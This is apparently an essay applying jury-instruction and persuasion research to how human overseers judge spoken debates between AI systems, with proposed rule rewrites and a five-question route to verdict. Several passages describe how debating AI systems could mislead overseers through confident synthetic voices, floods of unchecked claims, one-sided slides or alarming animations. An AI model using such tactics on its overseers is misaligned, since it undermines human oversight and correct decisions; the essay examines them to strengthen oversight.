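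They also collected court cases in which such mistakes were discovered. In a Texas civil case, a juror kept telling the others that "preponderance of the evidence" meant the same as "reasonable doubt". Preponderance only requires a claim to be more likely true than not, which is much less strict than the reasonable doubt standard used in criminal trials. The court let the verdict stand because misunderstanding an instruction did not count as misconduct. In a Missouri case, the jurors sent the judge a note asking, in effect, whether all the elements of a claim needed proof or only some. The judge pointed out that the word "and" connected the elements. Both sides agreed that this was accurate, but an appeal court ruled that the judge should not have elaborated on the standard wording.

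A company running AI debates can explain its rule as often as an overseer likes, but she may not realise that she needs an explanation. In Winchester, England, a researcher named Thomas showed a filmed trial to 243 people who had come to court for jury service. Slaw's *Are Juries Fair* reports that 68% of these jurors found the judge's directions easy to understand, but only a minority fully understood them. Among those who only heard the direction on self-defence, 31% answered both questions about it correctly, according to the Scottish Government review. Many jurors must have thought they understood the law when they didn't.

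### What different tests of understanding measure

Scores for understanding an instruction depend heavily on whether researchers ask people to paraphrase it, answer set questions about it or apply it to new facts. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, the judge gave mock jurors an instruction about misinformation. Only 6.5% mentioned it when asked to summarise the judge's instructions, but when asked directly whether they remembered it, 25% said they did not.

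A summary test therefore partly measures what comes to mind, and can understate what people know. A true-or-false test can overstate it, because about half of all guesses will be right. In an experiment by the linguist Janet Randall, students who listened to standard Massachusetts instructions answered 83% of the true-or-false questions correctly. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about 66% of the answers.

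Tests of application can mislead too, because people can reach the right answer for a bad reason. To check for this, Grixoni and Demir (2025), in *Reading or Listening Between the Lines*, had 60 students listen to a 12-minute recording of a Utah trial judge reading seven instructions for civil cases. The students then applied the instructions to five short scenarios and explained each answer. They chose correctly 71% of the time, but only 47% of all answers combined the right choice with a correct interpretation of the instruction. In another 22%, the choice was right but the explanation was wrong. For example, in a scenario about weighing evidence, one student chose the right answer but explained it with a rule about reporting jurors who misbehave.

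The hardest scenario required students to combine several instructions and judge for themselves how convincing the evidence was. Only 42% got it right, and 28% chose "don't know". An overseer's task is closer to this scenario than to the easier ones, because she can't learn from any instruction whether the objection about decoding is convincing.

Mock jurors typically understand 50% to 70% of standard instructions, according to a research review by Baguley, McKimmie and Masser that Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarises. Part of that range comes from differences between tests. An overseer's rule might be one sentence long, so these scores are a poor guide to how often she would misapply it. Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, because everyone takes the same test and only the instructions differ.

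### Plainer wording

California used to tell jurors, "Failure of recollection is common. Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." Randall (2019) gives this as an example of how hard instructions can be to understand. *Tackling Legalese* (2014) quotes the state's revised version, "People often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember."

Charrow and Charrow (1979) began the research on such changes. They rewrote 14 instructions for civil cases, removing technical words, multiple negatives and nested clauses. They then tested 48 people who had come to court for jury service, half on the old versions and half on the new. According to the Scottish Government review, the rewriting improved comprehension by 35% to 41%, depending on the measure. But each instruction was short and participants heard it without a trial, so they had little else to remember.

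Elwork, Alfini and Sales made the task more realistic in *Toward Understandable Jury Instructions* (1982). They showed 314 people a videotaped trial and then a video of a researcher reading the instructions. An examiner questioned each person separately, and the questions required short answers, so guessing would not have helped much. One of the trials was complicated, with a charge of attempted murder, several alternative charges and a plea of insanity. The researchers rewrote its instructions and then rewrote them again:

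| Version of the instructions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original | 51% |
| First rewrite | 66% |
| Second rewrite | 80% |

The second rewrite helped almost as much as the first, so one round of editing had left a lot of avoidable difficulty. The researchers also found a significant improvement when they repeated the comparison with 45 people who deliberated in groups of six.

Later studies found less benefit, partly because some of the rewriting was poor. Wiener and colleagues found no benefit from a simplified death penalty instruction in two studies with about 90 people each, but their version was a single 52-word sentence. Severance and Loftus tested 216 students on rewritten criminal instructions. The rewriting helped the students apply the rules to a new case but did not significantly improve their multiple-choice scores. When 306 members of the public took the same tests, only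 the instruction about a defendant's previous convictions showed a significant gain.

Randall's studies also found only small gains from plain English. In her first study, 58 students listened to either the standard Massachusetts instructions or plain English versions. They scored 77% on the standard instructions and 84% on the plain English ones. *Improving juror comprehension* (Randall, 2015) reports a larger study of 214 students, in which those who only listened scored 83% and 86%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Students who already answer most questions correctly don't have much room to improve. Instructions with more passive verbs and legal terms tended to produce lower scores, but there were only six instructions, and they also differed in other ways.

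Baguley and colleagues offer another explanation for the modest gains: the ideas cause more trouble than the words. They collected 121 instructions from 75 studies, with 12,184 participants, and checked whether each instruction shifted verdicts in the expected direction. For example, an instruction to be cautious about the prosecution's eyewitness should lead to more acquittals. Verdicts followed the instructions more closely when the concepts were simpler and when the main points came with less supporting material, but simpler sentences made no clear difference.

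Baguley and colleagues provide weaker evidence about wording than the experiment by Elwork and colleagues, because they compared instructions across studies with different cases, and a verdict can lean in the right direction for reasons unrelated to the instructions. But the distinction between words and ideas is useful, because an overseer may know the ordinary word "misleading" without realising that a debater can mislead her with a literally true statement.

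A rule seems easier to use when it is connected to concrete facts. Nelson (2013), in *Directing Jurors in England and Wales*, gave 102 members of the public one of three spoken summings-up after a simulated rape trial. One used standard model instructions, another worked evidence from the case into them, and the last also phrased them more like a story. Understanding improved with each step, most of all in applying the law to the evidence.

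### One debate rule, rewritten twice

Suppose a company's lawyers gave the overseer this rule:

> A judge must not decide in favour of a debater who has made a claim shown to be misleading, even if the debater's other claims are persuasive.

It contains four passive verbs and several words that few people use in conversation. A listener also has to hold "shall not be rendered in favour of a debater" in mind until she learns which debater it means. The first rewrite changes only the language:

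> A debater loses if its opponent shows that one of its claims is misleading. This applies even if its other claims are convincing.

The second adds an example to explain the idea:

> A debater loses if its opponent shows that one of its claims is misleading, even if its other claims are convincing. A true claim can still be misleading. Suppose one debater says a medicine is safe because nobody who finished the trial fell ill, and the other shows that half the patients felt sick and dropped out. The first debater loses, even if it was right about the price and the dose.

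The plain versions also make it easier to notice that the rule doesn't specify what happens if both debaters have misled the overseer. Under the lawyers' version, neither could win, but few people would work that out from hearing it once.

The example is about medicine so that it won't hint at which exchange should decide the debate about the script. Nelson's summings-up could refer to the case itself because the evidence was complete. A company could do the same by giving a second explanation after the debate, but whoever chose which exchanges to mention would have a lot of influence over the decision.

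Nobody has tested these versions on overseers, and the longer one may have a drawback. But in Baguley and colleagues' analysis, shorter instructions went with harsher verdicts regardless of their content, perhaps because people feel surer when they have less to consider. So cutting a rule to the minimum could also change decisions in ways its author didn't intend.

### Keeping a written copy

An overseer with a written copy of the rule doesn't have to remember it. Experiments conflict on whether the copy also helps her understand it.

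In Thomas's study, the share of people who answered both questions about self-defence correctly rose from 31% to 48% when they also had the direction in writing, though more than half still got at least one question wrong. Semmler and Brewer also found that a written summary of self-defence law helped, in an experiment with 234 members of the public.

Randall gave half of her 214 students the text to follow while they listened. Having the text raised scores from 83% to 87% with the standard instructions and from 86% to 90% with the plain ones. Among the standard instructions, the gain was statistically significant only for the two hardest. Plain wording and the text together cut wrong answers from 17% to 10%. The students answered questions straight after each instruction, so they hardly needed the text as a reminder. An overseer who hears her rule before a twenty-minute debate might benefit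 more from having it in writing.

People with less formal education may also gain more from reading along. Randall, Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Improving Jury Instructions* (2017) with online participants whose backgrounds were closer to those of Massachusetts jurors. Reading along helped these participants more than it had helped the students.

Grixoni and Demir found no significant benefit from any combination of reading and listening. They divided their 60 students into five groups of 12. The group that only listened averaged 3.42 correct answers out of 5, and the other groups averaged between 3.17 and 3.83. With groups this small, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. The Utah instructions were also plain, so a written copy may have had little room to improve understanding. Students who kept a copy while answering were the most confident that they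 had done well, and those who only listened were the least confident. A copy may therefore raise an overseer's confidence more than her accuracy.

The evidence from real trials is also divided. In a Michigan project, Kramer and Koenig studied 600 jurors in criminal trials and found that those who had received written instructions understood them significantly better (*Do Jurors Understand Criminal Jury Instructions*). In Wisconsin, Heuer and Penrod randomly assigned trials to have written instructions or not, and found no difference in understanding.

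The timing of the questionnaires may explain the disagreement. Michigan jurors received theirs as soon as they finished serving, while Wisconsin jurors answered about two days after the trial on average. A written copy helps people while they have it in front of them, and the jurors no longer needed the law when they filled in the questionnaire. The two states also used different instructions and tests, so timing may not be the whole explanation.

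Even so, the Wisconsin jurors said that the written instructions were very helpful for settling disputes about the law. Written copies did not lengthen deliberations, and the trial judges did not find it a burden to provide them. Other research shows that juries use written copies. Forston, whose work Steele and Thornburg describe, recorded 16 juries deliberating a simulated case. Those with a written copy spent 14% of their time on the instructions, compared with 6% for those who had only heard them. When Diamond and colleagues recorded 50 real civil juries in Arizona, at least one juror read an instruction aloud in 46 of them. Jurors with a copy can also correct one another, which an overseer working alone can't do.

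A written copy doesn't make a confusing rule clear. Rose and Ogloff gave students a fifteen-page instruction on conspiracy law, either in writing or on videotape, and comprehension was low in both groups. A company would do better to shorten such a rule before printing it, and a short rule is easy to keep on screen while the debate plays.

### Hearing the rules before the evidence

Courts have traditionally explained the law after the evidence, when jurors can no longer use it to decide what to listen for. Pre-instruction means explaining the law before the evidence, either as well or instead. An overseer who already knows that one misleading claim can decide the debate has a reason to write down the remark about decoding when she hears it.

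Smith tested the timing of legal instructions with 125 people who watched a two-and-a-half-hour video of a murder trial. They heard the instructions before the evidence, after it, both times or not at all. People who heard them both times understood the law significantly better than those who heard them only afterwards. Hearing them only beforehand made no difference. Comprehension was poor in every group, and the timing didn't affect how much of the evidence people remembered. Smith suggested that people may not have understood the law well enough to organise the evidence around it.

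ForsterLee and Horowitz showed 120 members of the public a 70-minute civil trial. Those who heard the law before the evidence did remember more of the evidence, and they distinguished better between stronger and weaker claims. Those who also took notes did best. But no group heard the law both before and after the evidence. For those who heard it afterwards, the instructions came between the evidence and the memory test, so their memories of the evidence were slightly older.

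An experiment by Bourgeois and colleagues found that pre-instruction did not help people distinguish between plaintiffs. The Scottish Government review gives this result less weight because participants heard an audiotape instead of watching a video. But an audiotape, though less like a trial, is more like a spoken AI debate, so the result is a reason for caution here. In the Wisconsin trials, criminal jurors who received pre-instruction understood the law slightly better, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

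Some lawyers fear that jurors who know the rules early will also decide early and ignore evidence that doesn't fit their decision. The two experiments that checked found no sign of this. Smith asked people halfway through the trial whether they had formed a view of the verdict, and those who had already heard the law were more likely to be putting off the decision. Bourgeois and colleagues also asked at the halfway point, and people who had heard the law first were no more likely to have taken a side.

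It makes sense for an overseer to hear the rule before the debate and again just before deciding. If the rule is one or two sentences long, this takes less than a minute. Repeating the rule may matter more than giving it early, since Smith's participants gained nothing from hearing the law only at the beginning.

### Letting the listener ask questions

Jurors who are allowed to ask questions usually ask few. In 33 Wisconsin trials that allowed questions, jurors submitted 88, or 2.7 per trial. In a later study of 71 trials across the United States, jurors in 20 of the trials asked none. Mott's sample of 130 trials had a median of seven questions per trial, although one jury asked 130.

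Embarrassment is probably part of the reason. Matthews and colleagues interviewed real jurors in England, and 67% said they had wanted to ask something during the trial, but only half of those felt they could. Some thought it wasn't their place and worried that the question might be read out in court. An overseer talking to two AI systems doesn't have to ask her questions in front of a courtroom or go through a trial judge.

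It is less clear that asking questions would help. Dann and colleagues' mock trial about DNA evidence had two opposing experts, so it is the closest any jury experiment comes to a technical debate between two AI systems. Twenty of the juries could take notes and ask questions, and 14 of them asked questions, all about the experts' scientific evidence. The 20 juries understood the evidence no better than juries that could do neither, before or after deliberating. The experiment didn't test questions separately from notes, but since the two together didn't improve understanding, a large benefit from questions is unlikely.

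Khan and colleagues similarly found that letting people question the debaters in written AI debates did not change how accurately those people judged. Someone who doesn't understand a technical point may not know what to ask about it. If the overseer of the script has missed why the order of checking and decoding matters, she is unlikely to ask which comes first.

The Scottish Government review found no research on letting jurors ask questions once they have begun deliberating, which is when they are most likely to discover that they don't understand the law. An overseer with questions about the rule should ask the people running the debate, because a debater would have an incentive to explain it in a way that favoured its own side.

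### Routes to verdict

A route to verdict replaces a general explanation of the law with a written series of questions, mostly about facts, that leads jurors to a verdict. Clough, Spivak and colleagues (2018) argue for this approach in *The Judge as Cartographer and Guide* on the grounds that other reforms have brought only modest improvements. Trial judges in New Zealand's district courts already nearly always provide such a document, according to Victoria University of Wellington's *verdict on jury reforms*.

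The most informative experiment described in the Scottish Government review is by Ede and Goodman-Delahunty. They showed 183 Australians an hour-long film of a trial based on a real case. All the participants heard the same spoken directions. Some also received a written summary, some received a route to verdict, and the rest received nothing in writing. The participants then answered true-or-false questions about the law. Some questions only required them to recognise a correct statement of a rule, while others required them to understand the rule and use it.

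| Aid | Simple questions | Questions needing deeper understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Better than no aid, and better than the route | No significant difference from no aid |
| Route to verdict | Little difference from no aid | Better than no aid |

The written summary seems to have worked as a memory aid. People encountered the wording twice and could recognise it later, but this didn't help them apply it. The route left them much less to work out for themselves, because its questions set out what they had to decide and in what order. An overseer with a written copy of her rule could also recognise the wording but struggle to apply it.

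The experiment has limits. Participants didn't deliberate, and a true-or-false test rewards guessing. The spoken directions also didn't mention the route, which may have made the route less useful.

Other tests of routes have produced mixed results. Kelly found better comprehension in four experiments, but participants received the route together with other documents, so the route may not have caused the improvement. In an experiment with 665 people, Wiener and colleagues found that a route improved understanding of death penalty law, though plain language instructions improved it more. Their route did not explain what a mitigating factor was. Essex and Goodman-Delahunty found no benefit among 236 people called for jury service in Sydney, most of whom understood the law in the case well without help.

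A route can help only the juries that use it, and many don't. Ogloff gave one to mock juries drawn from 545 members of the public, who watched a two-and-a-half-hour trial and deliberated for up to two hours. The route did not significantly improve their understanding. When he and a colleague watched the recordings, they found that few juries were using it. Dann and colleagues gave juries a series of questions about DNA evidence. Only seven of 20 juries used it at all, and the two that tried to work through it gave up about halfway.

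In both experiments, nobody had told the juries how to use the document. Some juries in a later project in Australia and New Zealand set theirs aside because they couldn't see how it related to what they had heard. This suggests that the trial judge should explain the document aloud, but none of these studies compared juries who were given an explanation with juries who weren't. A company could avoid part of the problem by using software that presents one question at a time and requires an answer.

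### How the questions can change the outcome

Recent experiments suggest that routes to verdict can also push people towards a particular verdict. In *Question Trails*, Goldsmith (2023) gave online participants a short account of an alleged sexual assault, written to encourage either conviction or acquittal. Some also received a route to verdict, and others received the text of the law. If the route had worked, it would have made people less sensitive to the account's slant.

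In the first experiment, the route reversed the bias that appeared without it, and in the second it created a bias. In the third, neither group showed a bias. Goldsmith described the route as "unhelpful at best and harmful at worst". She then revised it twice to correct common misunderstandings of what counts as a reasonable belief in consent. The first revision increased guilty verdicts because more people decided that the accused had not believed there was consent, and the second increased them because more people decided that his belief was unreasonable.

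*Diverging Decisions* (Burd, Hans and colleagues, 2025) compared verdict forms in a defamation case. In one experiment, 267 people read a summary of the case, and in another, 292 heard a mock trial and deliberated. People who only chose a winner sided with the plaintiff more often than people who had to answer a series of questions. In the second experiment, the people answering questions also had to give reasons.

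Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose a plaintiff has to win on four separate questions and has an 80% chance on each. If the answers are independent, the plaintiff wins all four only 41% of the time. Someone who makes one overall judgment may not require the plaintiff to win every point. Similarly, in a debate about the script, the form would favour running it if the objecting system had to win all four questions to block it, and would favour blocking it if the defending system had to win all four.

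Burd and colleagues also describe an experiment with mock judges in which giving reasons before the judgment greatly reduced the effect of emotion, while giving them afterwards did not. Reasons that people give after deciding may simply defend the choice. An overseer should therefore write down what she thinks about the key exchange before she picks a winner.

### A five-question route for an overseer

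A route for the rule about misleading claims could look like this:

1. Has either system shown that a claim by the other is false or misleading? Check your notes and the list of disputed points before you answer. If yes, write down the claim and the objection. If no, go to question 5.
2. Did the system that made the claim answer the objection? Find the exchange in the transcript and read all of it.
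3. Does the objection still stand? Write down why. If it does not, go back to question 1 and look for another.
4. Has the objecting system also made a claim that its opponent showed to be false or misleading? If no, choose the objecting system. If yes, go to question 5.
5. Taking the whole debate together, can you tell which answer is right? If yes, choose it. If no, record that you are undecided, and the script will not run.

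In the debate about the script, the overseer writes down the first system's claim that the script checks every file name. The objection is that the script checks each name before decoding it. She reads the exchange, finds that the first system never answered the objection, and writes that an encoded name could get through. If she finds no misleading claim by the second system, she blocks the script at question 4. She doesn't have to tally which system did better on permissions and backups.

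Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's result on the harder questions is the main support for using such a route, though Goldsmith's experiments show that it could also do harm. The instruction in question 1 to check notes and a list is based on the finding that people recognise far more than they can recall. Without it, an overseer who has forgotten the remark about decoding would answer no and skip the next three questions. The instruction in question 3 to write down the reason is based on the experiment on mock judges, although that experiment concerned emotion rather than technical mistakes.

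Less evidence supports using the transcript in question 2. No jury experiment has tested directing people to a specific passage, and a full transcript didn't help mock juries reach the correct awards in Horowitz and ForsterLee's civil case. Question 2 includes the transcript because a short passage is quick to read and the overseer may have misheard it.

Question 5 needs a default, as courts have, because some debates will leave the overseer unsure. Under the plain Massachusetts instruction in Randall's study, jurors must decide for the defendant if the evidence is equally strong on both sides. Grixoni and Demir's students often chose "don't know" on the hardest scenario, so overseers would probably use that option too. No experiment shows how often they should use it, or whether these five questions are in the best order.

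More questions also give an overseer more chances to make a mistake. If she had a 90% chance of answering each of the first four correctly, and her mistakes were independent, she would get all four right about 66% of the time. Some mistakes would still lead her to the right system, but others would send her down the wrong branch.

A company could look for such mistakes before using the route on real decisions. It could write short practice debates in which the rule gives a definite answer, have people work through the route, and ask them to explain each step. If many went wrong at the same question, the company could rewrite that question and test it on new people. Elwork and colleagues' second rewrite raised scores from 66% to 80%, which suggests that another round of rewriting and testing would be worthwhile.

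## How voice and visual aids affect persuasion and understanding

Practice debates can also show whether a particular voice or diagram helps overseers decide correctly. Some formats help a listener understand an argument, while others only make the speaker more convincing, and the listener may not notice the difference. In the debate about the file-deleting script, an animation of an encoded name getting past the check could help the overseer understand the objection. A more confident voice might lead her to accept the objection without giving her any further reason to.

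### A test for any format

A format aids understanding if it helps the true side more than the false one. Suppose overseers pick the right side in 60% of practice debates when neither side has the format. The company then gives it to the honest side alone in some debates and to the dishonest side alone in others. These invented results show two ways the test could come out:

| Who has the format | Right decisions if it only persuades | Right decisions if it aids understanding |
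|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% | 60% |
| Honest side only | 70% | 75% |
| Dishonest side only | 50% | 57% |
| Average of the two one-sided cases | 60% | 66% |

A format that only persuades adds ten points for whichever side uses it, so the gains and losses cancel out. The other format adds 15 points when the honest side uses it and subtracts only three when the dishonest side does. The company should also test the format with both sides using it, since the effect may differ.

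Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on rhetoric in written debates. Rhetorical devices moved readers towards whichever side used them, but accuracy stayed about the same. Most research on voices and pictures is harder to interpret because it deals with products, politics or mock cases that have no known right answer.

### What a confident voice adds

People can persuade others by changing how they speak, even when the words stay the same. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, recorded 24 people reading a positive review of a smart television, once normally and once trying to persuade a listener to buy it. Other participants each heard one recording and rated how likely they would be to buy the television and how satisfied they would be with it. Half of these listeners also saw a notice suggesting that the manufacturer had paid the speaker.

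Across four experiments, speakers who tried to persuade with their voices succeeded, even when listeners could tell that they were trying to. These speakers tended to speak louder and vary their volume more, which made them sound more confident without making them seem less sincere.

A person's confidence can be useful evidence because people often sound less sure when they are guessing, but a synthetic voice can sound equally sure of everything. If a debating system controls its own voice and training rewards it for winning, it will probably learn to sound confident whether or not its argument is good.

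Warning the overseer may not help much. Van Zant and Berger cite earlier research in which people discounted confident words from a source they knew to be biased but were still influenced by a confident manner. They suggest that listeners find it hard to say when a tone of voice is too confident and so give the speaker the benefit of the doubt.

### Spoken and written recommendations

Researchers at Stanford found that people were slightly more likely to follow a recommendation they heard than one they read. *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* (Reese, 2023) describes their experiments with products such as brownies, blenders and beer. The effect appeared even with a computer-generated voice.

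People probably follow spoken recommendations more often than written ones because speech disappears. When the researchers made each written word vanish shortly after it appeared, people followed the written recommendation as often as the spoken one. The researchers think that disappearing information creates an urge to act on it. If so, an overseer who only listens may decide too soon, and keeping a transcript on screen might reduce that pressure. But the messages were short and simple, and people acted on them almost immediately, so a twenty-minute technical argument could have a different effect.

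Studies of voice and text assistants conflict. In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), 450 people used a text assistant or one of two voice assistants, one of which also displayed the conversation as text. People found the text assistant more human-like, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Seeing it as more human-like improved their opinion of the brand and made them more willing to buy. Listening also took more mental effort, which seems to have made people more aware that the assistant was trying to persuade them.

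Voice quality may explain part of the conflict. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) had 212 people talk to an assistant that recommended a camera. A voice whose intonation fitted what the user already knew was more persuasive than text. Synthetic voices are still improving, so the 2022 result may not apply to the voices a company would use now.

Intonation could both persuade a listener and help her understand. If a debater stresses "after" in "the script decodes the name after checking it", the overseer is more likely to notice the word that matters. The camera experiment measured attitudes to the brand, so it doesn't show whether people understood the recommendation better.

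*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) provides the clearest evidence that a voice can make answers more persuasive without adding information. In the experiment, 2,165 Americans asked a simulated AI system prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking. Everyone could read the answers, and some also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. Those who heard the voice rated the same information as more accurate. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were no less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere.

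In a debate, both systems would get this advantage, so it might largely cancel out. In a consultancy, it would make the overseer more likely to believe the one system she hears. A company that adds a voice to a written consultancy for convenience could make its overseers more trusting without making them better informed.

### Phone calls from AI systems with male or female voices

*Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers led by Ethan Busby at Brigham Young University. They recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025 and asked for their views on government spending on defence and on aid to the poor. An AI system then talked to each person by phone and tried to change their view on one of these issues. The systems all had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly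 gave each a male-sounding or female-sounding voice.

The sex of the voice made no meaningful difference to persuasion overall. However, *The Sound of Persuasion*, the research group's own summary, reports that female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, but male-sounding voices were not. Among the people called, women were generally more willing than men to revise their views, and the calls affected opinions about defence more than opinions about aid to the poor.

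This experiment compared one kind of voice with another, so it can't show whether speech is more persuasive than text. It also doesn't show whether people understood the arguments, and neither of the issues argued has a right answer to score people against. The result can still help a company choose voices for two AI debaters. Giving one a male voice and the other a female voice probably wouldn't favour either side in most debates, but it could on some topics.

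*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a much smaller experiment that compared spoken AI arguments with ordinary conversation. In the argument group, 24 people talked aloud with an AI system for four turns while a transcript appeared on screen. Their views moved more than the control group's, but the paper's totals imply that the control group had only nine people. The transcript also makes it impossible to say how much of the effect came from the voice.

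Other features of a voice may matter more than its sex. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that’s powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research finding that voices similar to the listener's own are more persuasive. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* reports another study, in which people enjoyed using assistants with humanlike voices more and therefore saw less security risk. A pleasant voice could therefore be a disadvantage for an overseer deciding whether a script is safe to run.

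There may be no voice that is neutral on every topic. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Hu, Yu and Liang (2025) analysed five field experiments with 123,946 automated calls. They argue that the effects of a voice's emotional tone, apparent age and apparent gender depend on how well these traits suit the situation. Swapping the two systems' voices between overseers, so that neither voice is always used for the same side, would be easier than finding a neutral voice.

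### Why AI systems beat expert debaters in text

In written conversations, AI systems are now more persuasive than expert humans, mainly because they can supply much more information in the same time. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them.

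The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted people's views more. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly human speed and length.

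| Persuader | Average words per message | Average seconds before a reply | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | |

The coached debaters and the restricted AI were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and of how well the other side understood them by about seven.

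Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up.

Making many claims seems to help a speaker whether or not the claims are true. The researchers could not tell why. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that appeals to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The last explanation is the most worrying for spoken debate, because a long list can impress a listener who hasn't followed it.

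Training could make the problem worse. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier study of 76,977 people by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one method, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the person's belief most. Developers who train debaters with a model of overseers' decisions would do something similar.

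These conversations had only one persuader, whereas a debate has an opponent who can point out false claims. The opponent can't answer 37 claims in detail, but under the rule about misleading claims it doesn't have to, so it can spend its whole turn on the worst one. An overseer who compares how many good points each side made, instead of applying that rule, would reward the longer list.

### Whether speech would slow an AI system down enough

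Speaking aloud would limit an AI system's output much less than the restriction in this experiment did. The restricted AI produced about 36 words a minute, counting the time before each reply, while ordinary speech is around 150. The averages in the paper imply that the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which would take nearly 13 minutes to read aloud, and the restricted AI wrote about 350, which would take about two and a half minutes.

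Speech would help human speakers more than AI systems, because people talk several times faster than the debaters wrote their messages. Experts might therefore come closer to matching an AI system in a spoken debate. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this to future research. They suggest that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more in person, but cite other studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

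When two AI systems debate with equal speaking time, neither can win by producing more words, but either can still fit more claims into the same time. The restricted AI made a claim about every 29 words and the unrestricted AI about every 52, perhaps because short messages leave less room for explanation. At those rates, ten minutes of speech would contain about 30 to 50 claims.

That is far too many for an overseer to weigh by ear, and speeding up the recording would make it worse. A time limit could even encourage debaters to cut the explanations a listener needs most. Limiting the number of claims in each turn might be better, with the debater using the remaining time to explain them. No experiment appears to have tested whether this makes overseers more accurate.

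### The audience votes on Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater lost its 2019 debate with Harish Natarajan by the official vote, but the audience thought it was more informative. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare. Project Debater argued for subsidising preschools and Natarajan argued against. Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) gives the results:

| Audience view | Before | After |
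|---|---|---|
| For subsidies | 79% | 62% |
| Against subsidies | 13% | 30% |

Another 58% of the audience said that Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge, compared with 20% who chose Natarajan.

The official vote made Project Debater's task much harder than Natarajan's. Because 79% of the audience already agreed with it, it could gain at most 21 points, while he could gain 87. If a fifth of each side had switched, Project Debater would have lost about 16 points and gained fewer than three. Natarajan may well have argued better, but the vote is weak evidence that he did.

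Project Debater's voice may also have put it at a disadvantage. TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* describes the voice as too monotone to sound human, with an irregular rhythm. Natarajan also changed the question, arguing that governments could do more for equality by spending the money elsewhere. Both sides had equal speaking time, so the AI could not overwhelm him with text, as later systems could with debaters who had to type.

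Noam Slonim, Project Debater's leader, told Scientific American that the system scored significantly higher than its human opponents for informing people in almost all its debates. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* reports that a majority of the audience at an earlier debate about space exploration thought the system had enriched their knowledge more than its opponent had. In a debate on telemedicine, the system won over nine people.

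But these votes measured whether people felt informed, and nobody seems to have tested what they had learned. A quiz on the facts would have been a better test. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people's feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to accurate ones. Slonim also suspected that audiences trust figures more when a machine presents them.

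The audience wasn't typical of the public either. TechSpot's *Human champion beats IBM's AI in debating challenge* reports that it included journalists, people from the technology industry and some of the area's best student debaters. Many had probably come to see what the machine could do.

### Slides that help memory and favour one side

A visual aid can improve memory and bias a decision at the same time. The Scottish Government review describes three experiments by Park and Feigenson in which 567 psychology students watched a 54-minute video about a racial discrimination case. Actors playing the two lawyers each made a statement, with neither, one or both using PowerPoint slides.

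Students remembered significantly more of what the lawyers said when there were slides, especially when only one side used them. Slides also moved judgments of liability towards the side that used them. Students rated lawyers with slides as more persuasive, more competent and better prepared.

Better memory could explain some of the bias, since people may favour the side whose arguments they remember. But the ratings suggest that slides also made the lawyers themselves look better. The case had no known right answer, so the experiments can't show whether slides helped the stronger side more than the weaker one. Slides from only one debater would be risky for an overseer, even if they helped her remember more.

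Pictures can also influence a decision by causing alarm. The Scottish Government review mentions one mock jury study in which graphic photographs of a crime scene made convictions more likely, and another in which a computer animation of the scene did the same in a terrorism case. The system arguing against the file-deleting script could show years of company records disappearing. The overseer would see how bad a mistake could be, but she needs to know whether the script checks names before decoding them.

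### Neutral explanations with pictures

Visual aids look more useful when someone neutral provides them. Brewer and colleagues had 189 people listen to a trial judge explain the law of self-defence. Some also saw animations that highlighted key words and acted out the ideas with figures like crash test dummies. The animations made little difference to law students but significantly improved understanding among adults without legal training, who then did as well as the students. An overseer who knows little about the subject of a debate is more like the untrained adults than the law students.

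A short lesson on the technical background can help too. Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson had 470 members of the public listen to a 35-minute trial recording while looking at photographs of the speakers. Some also received an expert's tutorial on DNA evidence, either spoken only or with three-dimensional images and graphics. Both tutorial groups understood the subject significantly better than people without a tutorial. The group with images scored highest, but its lead over the speech-only group was only marginally significant.

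Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the explanation itself. This is encouraging for spoken debate, because the participants followed the case mainly by ear. By contrast, jurors in Dann and colleagues' mock trials understood DNA evidence no better when they could take notes and ask questions. The two experiments used different cases and tests, but a company with limited time would probably do better to teach its overseers the basics first.

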